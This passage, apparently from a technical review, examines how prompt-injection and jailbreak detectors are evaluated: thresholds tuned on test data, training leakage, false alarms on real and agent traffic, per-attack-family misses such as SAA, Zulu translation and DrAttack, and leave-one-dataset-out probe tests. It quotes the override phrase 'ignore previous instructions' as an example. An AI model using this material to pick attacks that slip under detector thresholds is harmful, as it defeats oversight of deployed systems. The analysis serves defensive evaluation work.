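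They then tested GuardNet on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench and got an F1 of 0.714. They call this test blind, but they again swept the thresholds and reported the highest F1, which came at 0.80. At that threshold GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful requests and flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Flagging all 200 prompts would give an F1 of 0.667. The AUROC of 0.747 is better evidence because it does not depend on a threshold. Selection alone does not explain the drop in F1 from 0.92 to 0.71, because JailbreakBench consists of plain requests, while the first benchmark contains injections and jailbreaks.

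### Reflex-Guard and its easy harmless prompts

Ahmed and colleagues chose Reflex-Guard's default threshold of 0.25 on validation data. But they found the lower threshold, 0.03, by sweeping over the same 60 DrAttack prompts and 2,000 harmless prompts for which they report its results. The highest-scoring harmless prompt scored 0.027, just below that threshold.

Choosing the threshold this way is less of a problem for harmless prompts than it looks. If a developer sets the threshold just above the highest of *n* harmless scores, the 95% upper limit on the FPR is about 3/*n*, the same as for a threshold fixed beforehand that raised no false alarms. For 2,000 prompts, that is 0.15%. By the same calculation, if the detector catches all 60 attacks, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 5%.

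These limits apply only to further prompts of the same kinds. The 2,000 harmless prompts come from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions that also supplied the 13,000 harmless training prompts. They were easy for the detector, with a median score of 0.0003 and 99% of scores below about 0.009, so they are weak evidence of how it would score a student's honest question that uses DrAttack's phrasing. The limit for the attacks is also weak if the 60 prompts share a few templates, because they would then be equivalent to far fewer than 60 independent examples.

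The reported attack scores also conflict. Ahmed and colleagues say that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023. If so, a threshold of 0.03 would miss most of them, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag the harmless prompt that scored 0.027. But the researchers also report a mean DrAttack score of 0.05 and 100% detection at a threshold of 0.03. By all of these figures, DrAttack prompts score far below the other two attack types in the experiment. A test on fresh DrAttack and harmless prompts is needed to tell whether 0.03 separates the two.

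### Copies of test prompts in the training data

Leakage into the training data can inflate a score even if the developer tunes nothing on the test set. A detector may recognize a text it has already learned without having learned anything useful about other attacks. Suppose a share *d* of the test attacks have copies in the training data, and the detector catches all of those and a share D of the others. Then

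measured detection rate = *d* + (1 − *d*)D

If D is 80% and 30% of the test attacks have copies, the measured rate is 86%. If 95% have copies, it is 99%.

Exact duplicates, such as those in LLMail-Inject, are the simplest case. Near duplicates differ by a name, a typo or an added sentence. Paraphrases can have few words in common and still come from the same original prompt, or seed.

Ahmed and colleagues turned 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench into 800 test prompts by replacing words with synonyms and by translating texts into another language and back. They kept these prompts out of the training data, so the rewordings caused no leakage. If a developer instead made eight versions of each request and put a random 80% of all the prompts into training, each test prompt would have seven other versions, and the chance that none of them was in the training data would be 0.2⁷, or about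 1 in 78,000. Nearly every test prompt would then be a rewording of a training prompt.

Rewordings also make a result look more precise than it is, even without leakage. With a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for 800 independent prompts and 6 for 100. If the 800 prompts are eight versions each of 100 seeds, and all versions of a seed get the same verdict, the margin of error is still about 6 points.

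Leakage can also happen before training starts. Dwork and colleagues warn against selecting features on a dataset and then using the same data for the next step of the analysis. A developer makes this mistake by compiling a list of trigger words from all available prompts and only then splitting the prompts into training and test sets, because the test prompts have influenced the list.

### Finding near duplicates and splitting by group

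A search for near duplicates needs a measure of how similar two texts are. A common method cuts each text into overlapping strings of, say, five characters, called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two texts with shingle sets *A* and *B* is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For example, "ignore previous instructions" has 24 shingles and "ignore all previous instructions" has 28. They share 21 and have 31 distinct shingles between them, so J is 21/31, or about 0.68. The same insertion in a text of 500 characters would leave J at about 0.98. A single cutoff is therefore stricter for short prompts, and with a cutoff of 0.8, these two commands would count as unrelated.

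Comparing every pair exactly is slow, since 10,000 prompts form about 50 million pairs. MinHash speeds this up by replacing each text with a short signature. A function assigns each shingle in the text a random-looking number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest. When two texts are compared, every shingle that appears in either one is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two minimums match only if that shingle is in both texts. The probability of a match is therefore J. With 128 different functions, the share of matching minimums estimates J with a standard error of about 0.035 when J is 0.8.

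A second step, locality-sensitive hashing, avoids comparing all the signatures. It divides each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two texts only if at least one band is identical. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − J^*r*)^*b*

With 16 bands of 8 numbers each, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 95% chance of being compared, and a pair with a similarity of 0.4 has a 1% chance.

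Ahmed and colleagues used MinHash with a cutoff of 0.85 to remove near-duplicates from 1,000 human-written jailbreaks, which left 968. A search across collections can also find a prompt that one collection labels as an attack and another as harmless. But MinHash misses copies with different wording, and Goehausen and Sousa note that heavy paraphrasing, translation and encoding can all hide the link between a copy and its original. Comparing embeddings can find some of these copies, but a record of each prompt's seed is more reliable where one exists.

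The developer can then give the same group label to prompts that share a seed, come from the same document or are near duplicates. If prompt A resembles B, and B resembles C, all three belong in the same group even if A and C look different. The developer then assigns each whole group to training, validation or test data, as Shire and Kim did with rewordings in PIDS-Bench. Removing duplicates within the test set is not enough, because the remaining copy may still have a duplicate in the training data.

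Grouping doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on new sources, because two jailbreaks from the same collection can be in different groups and still share that collection's formatting.

### Released detectors and contaminated tests

A tester who downloads a finished detector can't split its training data by group, and the developers usually keep that data private. A detector trained on the deepset collection could score very well on deepset, but that score wouldn't show how it would do on other prompts.

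Contamination can also come from the pretrained language models inside detectors. Goehausen and Sousa think that deepset, BIPIA and similar collections almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of modern models, including the ones behind their own detector. This is probably less serious than training on labeled copies, because a model can be pretrained on an attack without learning to classify it as one. But some of the published files include the labels, so some risk remains.

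Contamination is also hard to prove from scores. Neves and colleagues report that Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 1.000 on their 50 prompts and 0.000 on JailbreakBench, which they interpret as evidence of memorization. But Protect AI built the detector to find injections, and the harmful half of JailbreakBench consists of plain requests, so a detector developed without any of the 50 prompts could produce the same two scores. A better check would compare the detector's detection rate on a public collection with its rate on new prompts written to the same specification after the detector's release.

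## Does a threshold hold on other traffic and other attacks?

A threshold's false-positive rate (FPR) and detection rate can both change when the detector runs on texts from a different source. Setting the threshold on separate calibration data and freezing it before the test avoids selection and leakage, but the threshold still comes from one collection of texts.

### Two ways a fixed threshold can fail

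At a fixed threshold, a change in users' harmless prompts affects only the FPR, and a change in attackers' techniques affects only the detection rate. Shire and Kim found a clear case of each in their subject slices. On legal texts, the word-frequency model's FPR rose to 25.2% with no change in its detection rate. On code, DistilBERT's detection rate fell.

A change in the FPR is much easier to notice than a change in the detection rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% FPR. It then flags 1.09% of all traffic. If the FPR doubles, it flags about 2.09%, and users will probably complain. If the detection rate drops to 10% instead, it flags 1.01%, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

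### Poor ranking and misplaced thresholds

A detector can miss attacks because it ranks them poorly or because the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose every attack scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and every harmless text scores below 0.2. The AUROC is 1, yet a threshold of 0.5 misses every attack. Lowering it to 0.25 catches them all without flagging any harmless text. Now suppose attacks and harmless texts are both spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The AUROC is 0.5, and every threshold flags the same share of harmless texts as of attacks.

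A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that moving the threshold will help, because the false-positive budget limits how far it can move. Ignoring ties,

AUROC = 1 − average share of harmless texts that outscore an attack

An AUROC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of harmless texts score higher than an attack. If that share is close to 6% for every attack, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate (FPR) misses nearly all the attacks, and one with an 8% FPR catches nearly all of them. For a developer who can accept at most a 5% FPR, the first threshold is already set correctly, so catching these attacks would require accepting more false alarms or finding a detector that ranks them higher.

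### When the harmless traffic changes

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts keep their FPR on real users' prompts. They used four detectors that read a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At several layers of the model, it counts how many malicious references are mixed in among the nearest harmless ones, then scores how unusual the pattern is.
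- GradSafe works with gradients, which describe how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect its output, and compares them with the gradients for safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect checks the activations for patterns associated with refusing a request.
- A linear probe is trained on the activations for MTK's reference prompts.

They added windowed perplexity, calculated over stretches of the prompt, as a baseline. They ran all five on 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

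For each combination, they set a threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 Dolly prompts, then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

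MTK flagged two to five times as many harmless prompts as its budget allowed. The researchers calculate that with only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 combinations are above that. The small calibration set was not the cause, because MTK's FPR was lower when they set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat.

Part of the gap for MTK and the probe arises because their reference data include other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore get low scores, and a threshold set on them is too low for other traffic. But windowed perplexity uses no reference data and still exceeded its budget on all four models, so real users' prompts must also differ from Dolly in other ways. The thresholds held up better, though not perfectly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, the two collections of real prompts.

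The threshold that caused the extra false alarms also made detection look better. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 across twelve jailbreak families. With a threshold set for a 5% FPR on ToxicChat, the average fell to 57.0%. A developer who tested only on Dolly would have seen 96.5% detection at an FPR of about 5%, but the detector could not achieve both on ToxicChat's real prompts.

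Harmless text in agents is also different, because much of it comes from tools. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms on two benchmarks with simulated tools, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Both include the tool calls that solve each task. Liu replayed these calls with no attack present and without running a language model, so every output was harmless.

At its default threshold, Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. If one flagged output stops a task, the detector would have blocked 69.1% of AgentDojo's tasks and 80.3% of τ-bench's. PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, scored a tool output containing only "Password updated." at 1.00.

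Formatting accounts for some of these errors. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and its detection rate stayed at about 74%. By contrast, both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of the outputs on each benchmark.

A detector's FPR on one agent benchmark was a fairly good guide to its FPR on the other. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, was 0.67 across the fifteen detectors, so about 83% of detector pairs were in the same order on both benchmarks, ignoring ties. The rates may well differ with real tools, whose outputs are messier, but developers can easily measure a detector's FPR by running it on harmless outputs from their own tools.

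### When the attacks change

Setting the threshold on real traffic controls the FPR but can leave large gaps between attack families. These are some of MTK's results on Llama-2, using the threshold that Tehabsim and colleagues set on ToxicChat. That threshold's actual FPR was 5.4%.

| Family | Type of attack | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Automatically evolved templates | 0.969 | 93.6% |
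| SAA | Text appended to a request | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR | Rewording by another language model | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| DrAttack | A request broken into parts | 0.922 | 58.4% |
| Zulu | Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| JailJudge | Prompts from a published collection | 0.895 | 54.8% |

Each family in the table has 500 prompts. SAA has a slightly higher AUROC than PAIR, but MTK caught 384 PAIR prompts and only 57 SAA prompts. If attacks and harmless prompts had scores that followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean a detection rate of about 72% at a 5% FPR.

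The detection rate on SAA prompts is so low because their scores are bunched just below the threshold. When the researchers lowered the threshold enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6%, the detection rate rose from 11.4% to 100%. On 500 harmless prompts, that is 11 more false alarms. The result therefore depends heavily on which prompts happened to be in the calibration set, and another sample could have put the threshold below nearly all of the SAA scores. On Llama-3, MTK caught only 0.2% of the SAA prompts, but the researchers consider that miss stable.

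A budget of 1% makes the gaps much wider. The best internal detector at that budget, the linear probe on Llama-3, caught 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families and had a mean AUROC of 0.938. MTK on the same model had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. At a 5% budget, MTK caught more than the probe, 74.2% to 68.3%. A developer with a 1% budget who chose between the two by AUROC would therefore have picked the wrong one.

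Detectors were also weak against different attacks. Windowed perplexity had a mean AUROC below 0.6 on every model, yet it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at a 1% false-alarm budget. It could therefore be useful as a second detector, though the two detectors' combined false alarms would have to stay within one budget.

Small counts make these averages imprecise. All families have equal weight, but one has only 19 prompts, so a single prompt changes its detection rate by more than five percentage points. The FPRs at the 1% budget are based on ten or fewer false alarms among 500 prompts. The four language models date from 2023 and 2024, and detectors may work better or worse on the internal signals of newer or larger ones. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking of detectors because they adapted HiddenDetect and ported GradSafe to three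 models it had not been released for. MTK's detection of some families also depends on which reference prompts it uses.

### Do the best-ranking detectors catch the most at a low FPR?

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found similar reversals among detectors that read only the text. The researchers trained word-frequency models, embedding models, two fine-tuned classifiers and several combinations on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset. They tested these detectors on three sets from other sources and averaged the results over three random splits of the original data.

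One of the new sets combines 339 injections with the 339 harmless prompts in NotInject:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% FPR | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.923 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |

The word-frequency model ranks prompts better overall and catches more attacks at a 10% FPR, but DeBERTa catches more at 1% and 5%. This reversal could be partly luck. With 339 harmless prompts, a 1% FPR allows only three false alarms, and DeBERTa's detection rate at that FPR had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the three splits.

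A larger set of 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts from the Qualifire benchmark gives firmer evidence. The detector with the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts) combined embeddings with hand-written rules. It scored 0.730 but caught only 6.3% of attacks at a 1% FPR. A combination of rules and RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to DeBERTa, had a lower macro-F1, 0.637, but caught more attacks, 11.8%, which is still too few for it to be much use as the only defense.

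The study provides little evidence on whether a threshold holds on other data. The researchers read the detection rates at low FPR from each test set's own ROC curve, which amounts to setting the threshold on the same harmless prompts used for testing. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the FPR could have been well above or below 1%. They did fix the thresholds for macro-F1 beforehand, but chose them on 149 validation prompts, only 41 of which were harmless.

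They suggest that poorly calibrated scores are a main cause of the low detection rates, though they did not measure calibration. That explanation doesn't fit detection rates at fixed FPRs, because rescaling scores without changing their order leaves those rates the same. Poor calibration could explain why a frozen threshold ends up too high or too low, but these detection rates are low because too many harmless prompts score higher than the attacks.

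Liu also set thresholds separately on each benchmark's harmless texts, and detection still varied widely. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data include 1,116 BIPIA texts, though none of the attacks in Liu's main test. Prismor, another detector, caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and 15.2% of those in τ-bench. Kendall's τ between the rankings of detectors by detection rate was 0.01 for BIPIA and AgentDojo, no better than chance, and 0.28 for AgentDojo and τ-bench.

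Two detectors caught more than 70% of the injections on both agent benchmarks: Horizon-Labs (82.2% and 100%) and Wolf Defender (73.8% and 90.8%). On BIPIA, they caught 37.7% and 3.5%, respectively. These rates are all somewhat inflated, because Liu chose the thresholds on the same harmless texts used for the evaluation. For τ-bench, Liu also chose to insert the attacks in product names, and a different position could favor other detectors.

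### A threshold from deepset on other data

Biswas kept each detector's threshold fixed while changing both the attacks and the harmless texts, much as happens when a developer tunes a detector on a public collection and then installs it. Biswas first set each threshold to give a 1% FPR on deepset's harmless prompts. The thresholds were 0.028 for Protect AI's detector, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and 0.021 for the smaller one, all far below the usual default of 0.5. Biswas then applied them to standalone jailbreak prompts and to BIPIA documents with two kinds of injection.

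| Detector | Test data | Attacks missed | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | deepset | 54.8% | 1.0% | 0.882 |
| | Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.3% | 0.986 |
| | Documents, scams or misinformation | 65.0% | 39.7% | 0.444 |
| | Documents, changed form of output | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | deepset | 53.2% | 1.0% | 0.942 |
| | Jailbreaks | 1.0% | 16.6% | 0.993 |
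| | Documents, scams or misinformation | 21.7% | 14.5% | 0.894 |
| | Documents, changed form of output | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | deepset | 83.7% | 1.0% | 0.777 |
| | Jailbreaks | 8.3% | 19.6% | 0.955 |
| | Documents, scams or misinformation | 90.0% | 2.7% | 0.694 |
| | Documents, changed form of output | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.585 |

The detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in deepset, so new data can't explain all of their misses. Some may be due to deepset's questionable labels. On jailbreaks, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 1.0% of attacks but flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts, far above its 1% limit. At the same thresholds, Protect AI's detector flagged 46.0% of the prompts in NotInject, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19.2% and the smaller one flagged 13.0%.

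On the documents, Protect AI's detector has an AUROC below 0.5, so harmless documents scored higher than attacks more often than not. When Biswas reset the threshold to give a 1% FPR on the documents, the threshold rose to 1.000 after rounding, and the detector missed 98.3% of the scam and misinformation attacks and 99.3% of the others. The same correction raised the larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 21.7% to 68.3% on the scam and misinformation attacks and from 69.3% to 96.0% on the others. With the deepset threshold, both detectors had therefore appeared to catch more attacks in documents than they could at a 1% FPR.

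Even when the attacks stay the same, the share a detector misses depends on which harmless texts were used to set its threshold. Biswas set three thresholds for Protect AI's detector, each with a 1% FPR on harmless texts from a different source. The detector missed 54.8% of deepset's attacks with the threshold from deepset, 82.5% with the one from BIPIA's documents and 95.4% with the one from NotInject.

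Biswas also tested a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge. The score was the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a text contained an injection. On documents with instructions to change the form of the output, the judge had an AUROC of 0.909, far above the three detectors, but it missed 80.5% of the attacks at the threshold from deepset. Its FPR was 0.1%, about one false alarm in 778 documents, so a lower threshold could have stayed within the FPR budget.

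Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong. The low FPR partly supports this, but the AUROC does not show how many more attacks the judge would catch at a 1% FPR. MTK had an even higher AUROC on SAA and still caught almost no attacks on Llama-2 at that FPR. Finding out requires setting the judge's threshold on one set of harmless documents and testing it on another.

The samples in this study are small. The documents contain 60 scam or misinformation attacks and 150 of the other kind. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 21.7% of the 60, with a 95% interval from 11.7% to 33.3%. All the document attacks come from BIPIA, and Biswas always placed the instruction at the end. The broad result, that the same threshold gives very different error rates on different data, is much more certain than any single percentage in the table.

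### Confident misses and calibration error

The attacks these detectors missed had average scores between about 0.001 and 0.007, which Biswas notes is clearly below even the low thresholds in this test.

Developers often plan to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, for example by blocking texts that score above 0.7 and reviewing those between 0.3 and 0.7. A missed attack that scores 0.002 would never reach the reviewer, and the application would treat it as safe. But if most harmless texts score 0.0005, a threshold between those two scores could still catch the attack.

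Developers who want to know whether they can trust scores as probabilities often calculate the expected calibration error. They sort all the texts into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of texts there that are attacks:

calibration error = sum over bins of (*n*_b / *N*) × |average score − share of attacks|

*n*_b is the number of texts in a bin and *N* is the total. A value near zero is supposed to mean that the scores are reliable. On documents with scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model had a calibration error of 0.062, which looks good.

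But that test set has 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so the pooled calibration error mostly reflects the harmless ones. A useless detector that scored every text 0 would put them all in one bin, with an average score of 0 and an attack share of 60/838, or 7.2%. Its calibration error would be 0.072, only slightly worse than Prompt Guard 2's. The rarer the attacks are, the less their scores affect the error. With one attack per 1,000 texts, the same detector would have an error of 0.001.

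Biswas therefore also calculates the error on the attacks alone. Every text in this group is an attack, so the correct score is always 1 and the error is simply 1 minus the average score. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, it was 0.907:

| Injections in documents, larger Prompt Guard 2 | Share of attacks | Calibration error, all texts | Error on attacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams or misinformation | 7.2% | 0.062 | 0.907 |
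| Changed form of output | 16.2% | 0.159 | 0.997 |

In the second row, the pooled error almost equals the share of attacks, which is the pooled error of a detector that scores every text 0.

Even perfectly calibrated scores can produce the high error on attacks alone that Biswas describes as miscalibration. If a detector couldn't tell attacks from harmless documents and gave all 838 documents a score of 0.072, the share that were attacks, its scores would be calibrated and the pooled error would be 0. The error on attacks alone would still be 0.928. That error shows how low the attacks score, which matters if an application treats a low score as proof of safety, but it doesn't show whether a better threshold exists. On the scam and misinformation documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 gave attacks an average score of only 0.093, yet it ranked most of them above most of the harmless documents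 (AUROC 0.894). With a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms, it still missed 68.3% of the attacks.

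## How far does detection fall on attacks from an unseen source?

Detectors usually catch fewer attacks from sources that were absent from their training data. The drop ranges from about one percentage point to almost the entire detection rate. To measure it properly, researchers have to train the detector themselves and control which sources it learns from, which they can rarely do when testing released detectors.

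### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test with *K* datasets has five steps:

1. Set aside one dataset completely, including its harmless texts.
2. Train the detector on the other *K* − 1 datasets, and choose its settings and threshold without looking at the one set aside.
3. Score the detector on the dataset set aside.
4. Put that dataset back, set aside the next one and train a new detector from scratch.
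5. After *K* rounds, report the result for each dataset, with an average if one is useful.

A random split puts part of every dataset into training and the rest into the test, so both sides share each dataset's formatting and style even if no prompt appears in both. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes that overlap by keeping all of the test dataset out of training.

Researchers can also leave a whole attack category out of training. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, so a detector trained without AdvBench can still learn about them from HarmBench. If both are left out, the detector has to recognize these requests from what it has learned about jailbreaks and injections. This is usually a harder test, and it measures whether a detector can handle a new type of attack rather than a new collection of a familiar type.

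LODO is an established method in other areas of machine learning. Fomin applied it to malicious-prompt detectors and measured how much a random split overstates their performance.

### Results on 17 datasets

Fomin's benchmark has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are attacks. Fomin merged Gandalf with Mosscap, then held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn. The detectors were linear probes on the activations of four language models. For comparison, Fomin also ran random five-fold cross-validation on all the prompts.

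| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four probes score almost the same under cross-validation but differ by up to nine points under LODO. Fomin also ran LODO with Llama-3.3-70B and got an AUROC of 0.910, no better than with the 8-billion-parameter version.

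These AUROCs pool the predictions from all 17 rounds, so they compare attacks scored by one probe with harmless texts scored by another. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks the texts in its own dataset well. But the probes also rank texts poorly within some datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for a single dataset ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard, a general collection of injections and harmless prompts.

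Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on prompts from a familiar source with accuracy when the whole source was missing from training:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, LODO | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
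| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the falls are approximate. The official deepset test has only 116 prompts and a margin of error of about seven points, so the probe may not have done worse on deepset.

Enron contains only harmless emails, so its row means that the false-positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. This is probably because, without Enron, most emails left in the training data come from LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, where nearly all emails contain attacks. A probe trained on this data can learn to treat an email as a sign of an attack.

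Datasets with only one class make this kind of error easy, but they are only part of the problem. On the five datasets with a reasonable mixture of attacks and harmless texts, the average fall from cross-validation to LODO was still 12.5 points.

Detection also varied widely between attacks of the same type. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mostly of plain harmful requests, but at a threshold of 0.5 the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted material, which a detector trained on requests about weapons and malware may classify as harmless. Results also differed between language models. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

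Some of these misses come from the threshold. The threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Across all LODO predictions, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 would raise F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. But a developer needs labeled prompts from a new source to find the best threshold for it.

The published 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.912 runs from 0.911 to 0.915, but it treats each prompt as an independent observation. For measuring how well a detector performs on a new source, the experiment has only 17 observations, one per dataset, and they differ greatly. The AUROC on another 17 datasets could easily fall well outside that interval.

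### Comparison with released detectors

Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with other companies' detectors. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its FPR on the harmless datasets matched the other detector's. The table gives detection rates, with the probe tested by LODO.

| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Agent attacks | Extraction |
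|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | not tested | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | not tested | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

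In the paper's table, Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many indirect injections as the probe and more than twice as many jailbreaks. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that probes lead all three rivals on indirect injections at matched FPRs. The probe did better than Prompt Guard 2 only on plain harmful requests, which Meta did not design Prompt Guard 2 to flag. At the higher FPRs, the probe caught far more indirect injections than Llama Guard 3 or the judge.

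Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on extraction attacks may not show that it can recognize them. Fomin joined all the messages in each conversation into one text before scoring it, so every text contains the same system prompt about a secret password. A detector that reacted to the system prompt would flag them all, whatever the user had written. Mosscap has no harmless conversations with that system prompt that could rule out this explanation.

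The judge caught between 11% and 93% of a sample of indirect injections, depending on which of four wordings was used for its instructions. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. The best usable wording caught 46.0% at an FPR of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at 3.4%. The released detectors may have an advantage over the probe, because their developers could have trained them on some of the test datasets, whereas LODO excludes each test dataset from the probe's training data.

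### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

Fomin suggests that probes learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but don't themselves indicate an attack. Probes could easily learn such shortcuts because the activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets.

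This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero for any given text. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active at a time. A single feature often corresponds to a recognizable subject or style, such as toxic role-play, so researchers can inspect what a detector relies on. With the raw activations instead of these features, the dataset classifier was still right 89.1% of the time.

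To find possible shortcuts, Fomin measured how much of each feature's weight survives when a dataset is removed from training. For feature *j*, the retention is

*r*_j = min over datasets *i* of (*w*_j^(−*i*) / *w*_j)

where *w*_j is the feature's weight in a detector trained on all the datasets, and *w*_j^(−*i*) is its weight when dataset *i* is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets, 1.9 without Enron and 0.06 without jayavibhav. If no other removal lowers the weight further, its retention is 0.06/2.0, or 0.03. A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing, and a negative one means that its weight changes sign.

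Fomin classified features that lose more than half of their weight as shortcuts. These made up 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Llama-3.1-8B, the share would fall to 14% if only features that keep less than 30% of their weight counted as shortcuts, and rise to 56% if the cutoff were 70%.

Eight of the 14 features on Llama-3.1-8B were active about equally often on attacks and harmless texts, so their weights probably reflected a dataset's format. The other six were at least one and a half times as likely to be active on attacks, so a developer who checked only how often features appear in each class would have mistaken them for good signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

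Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut, though. If only one dataset contains a certain attack technique, a feature that correctly recognizes that technique will lose its weight when the dataset is removed. Weight can also move between two features that carry similar information, with little effect on the detector's decisions.

Fomin tested the suspect features directly by deleting all 14 and running LODO again. The average AUROC across the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, with a rise of 2.8 points on deepset and a fall of 2.4 on jayavibhav. Other features evidently made up for the deleted ones, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The result doesn't rule shortcuts out either, because thousands of remaining features could still carry information about the dataset.

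Fomin also tried seven remedies, most of them standard methods for making a classifier work on new sources:

| Remedy | Change in LODO result, points |
|---|---|
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / square root of that size | −0.5 |
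| Balance attacks and harmless texts | 0.0 |
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Set the 22 suspect features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

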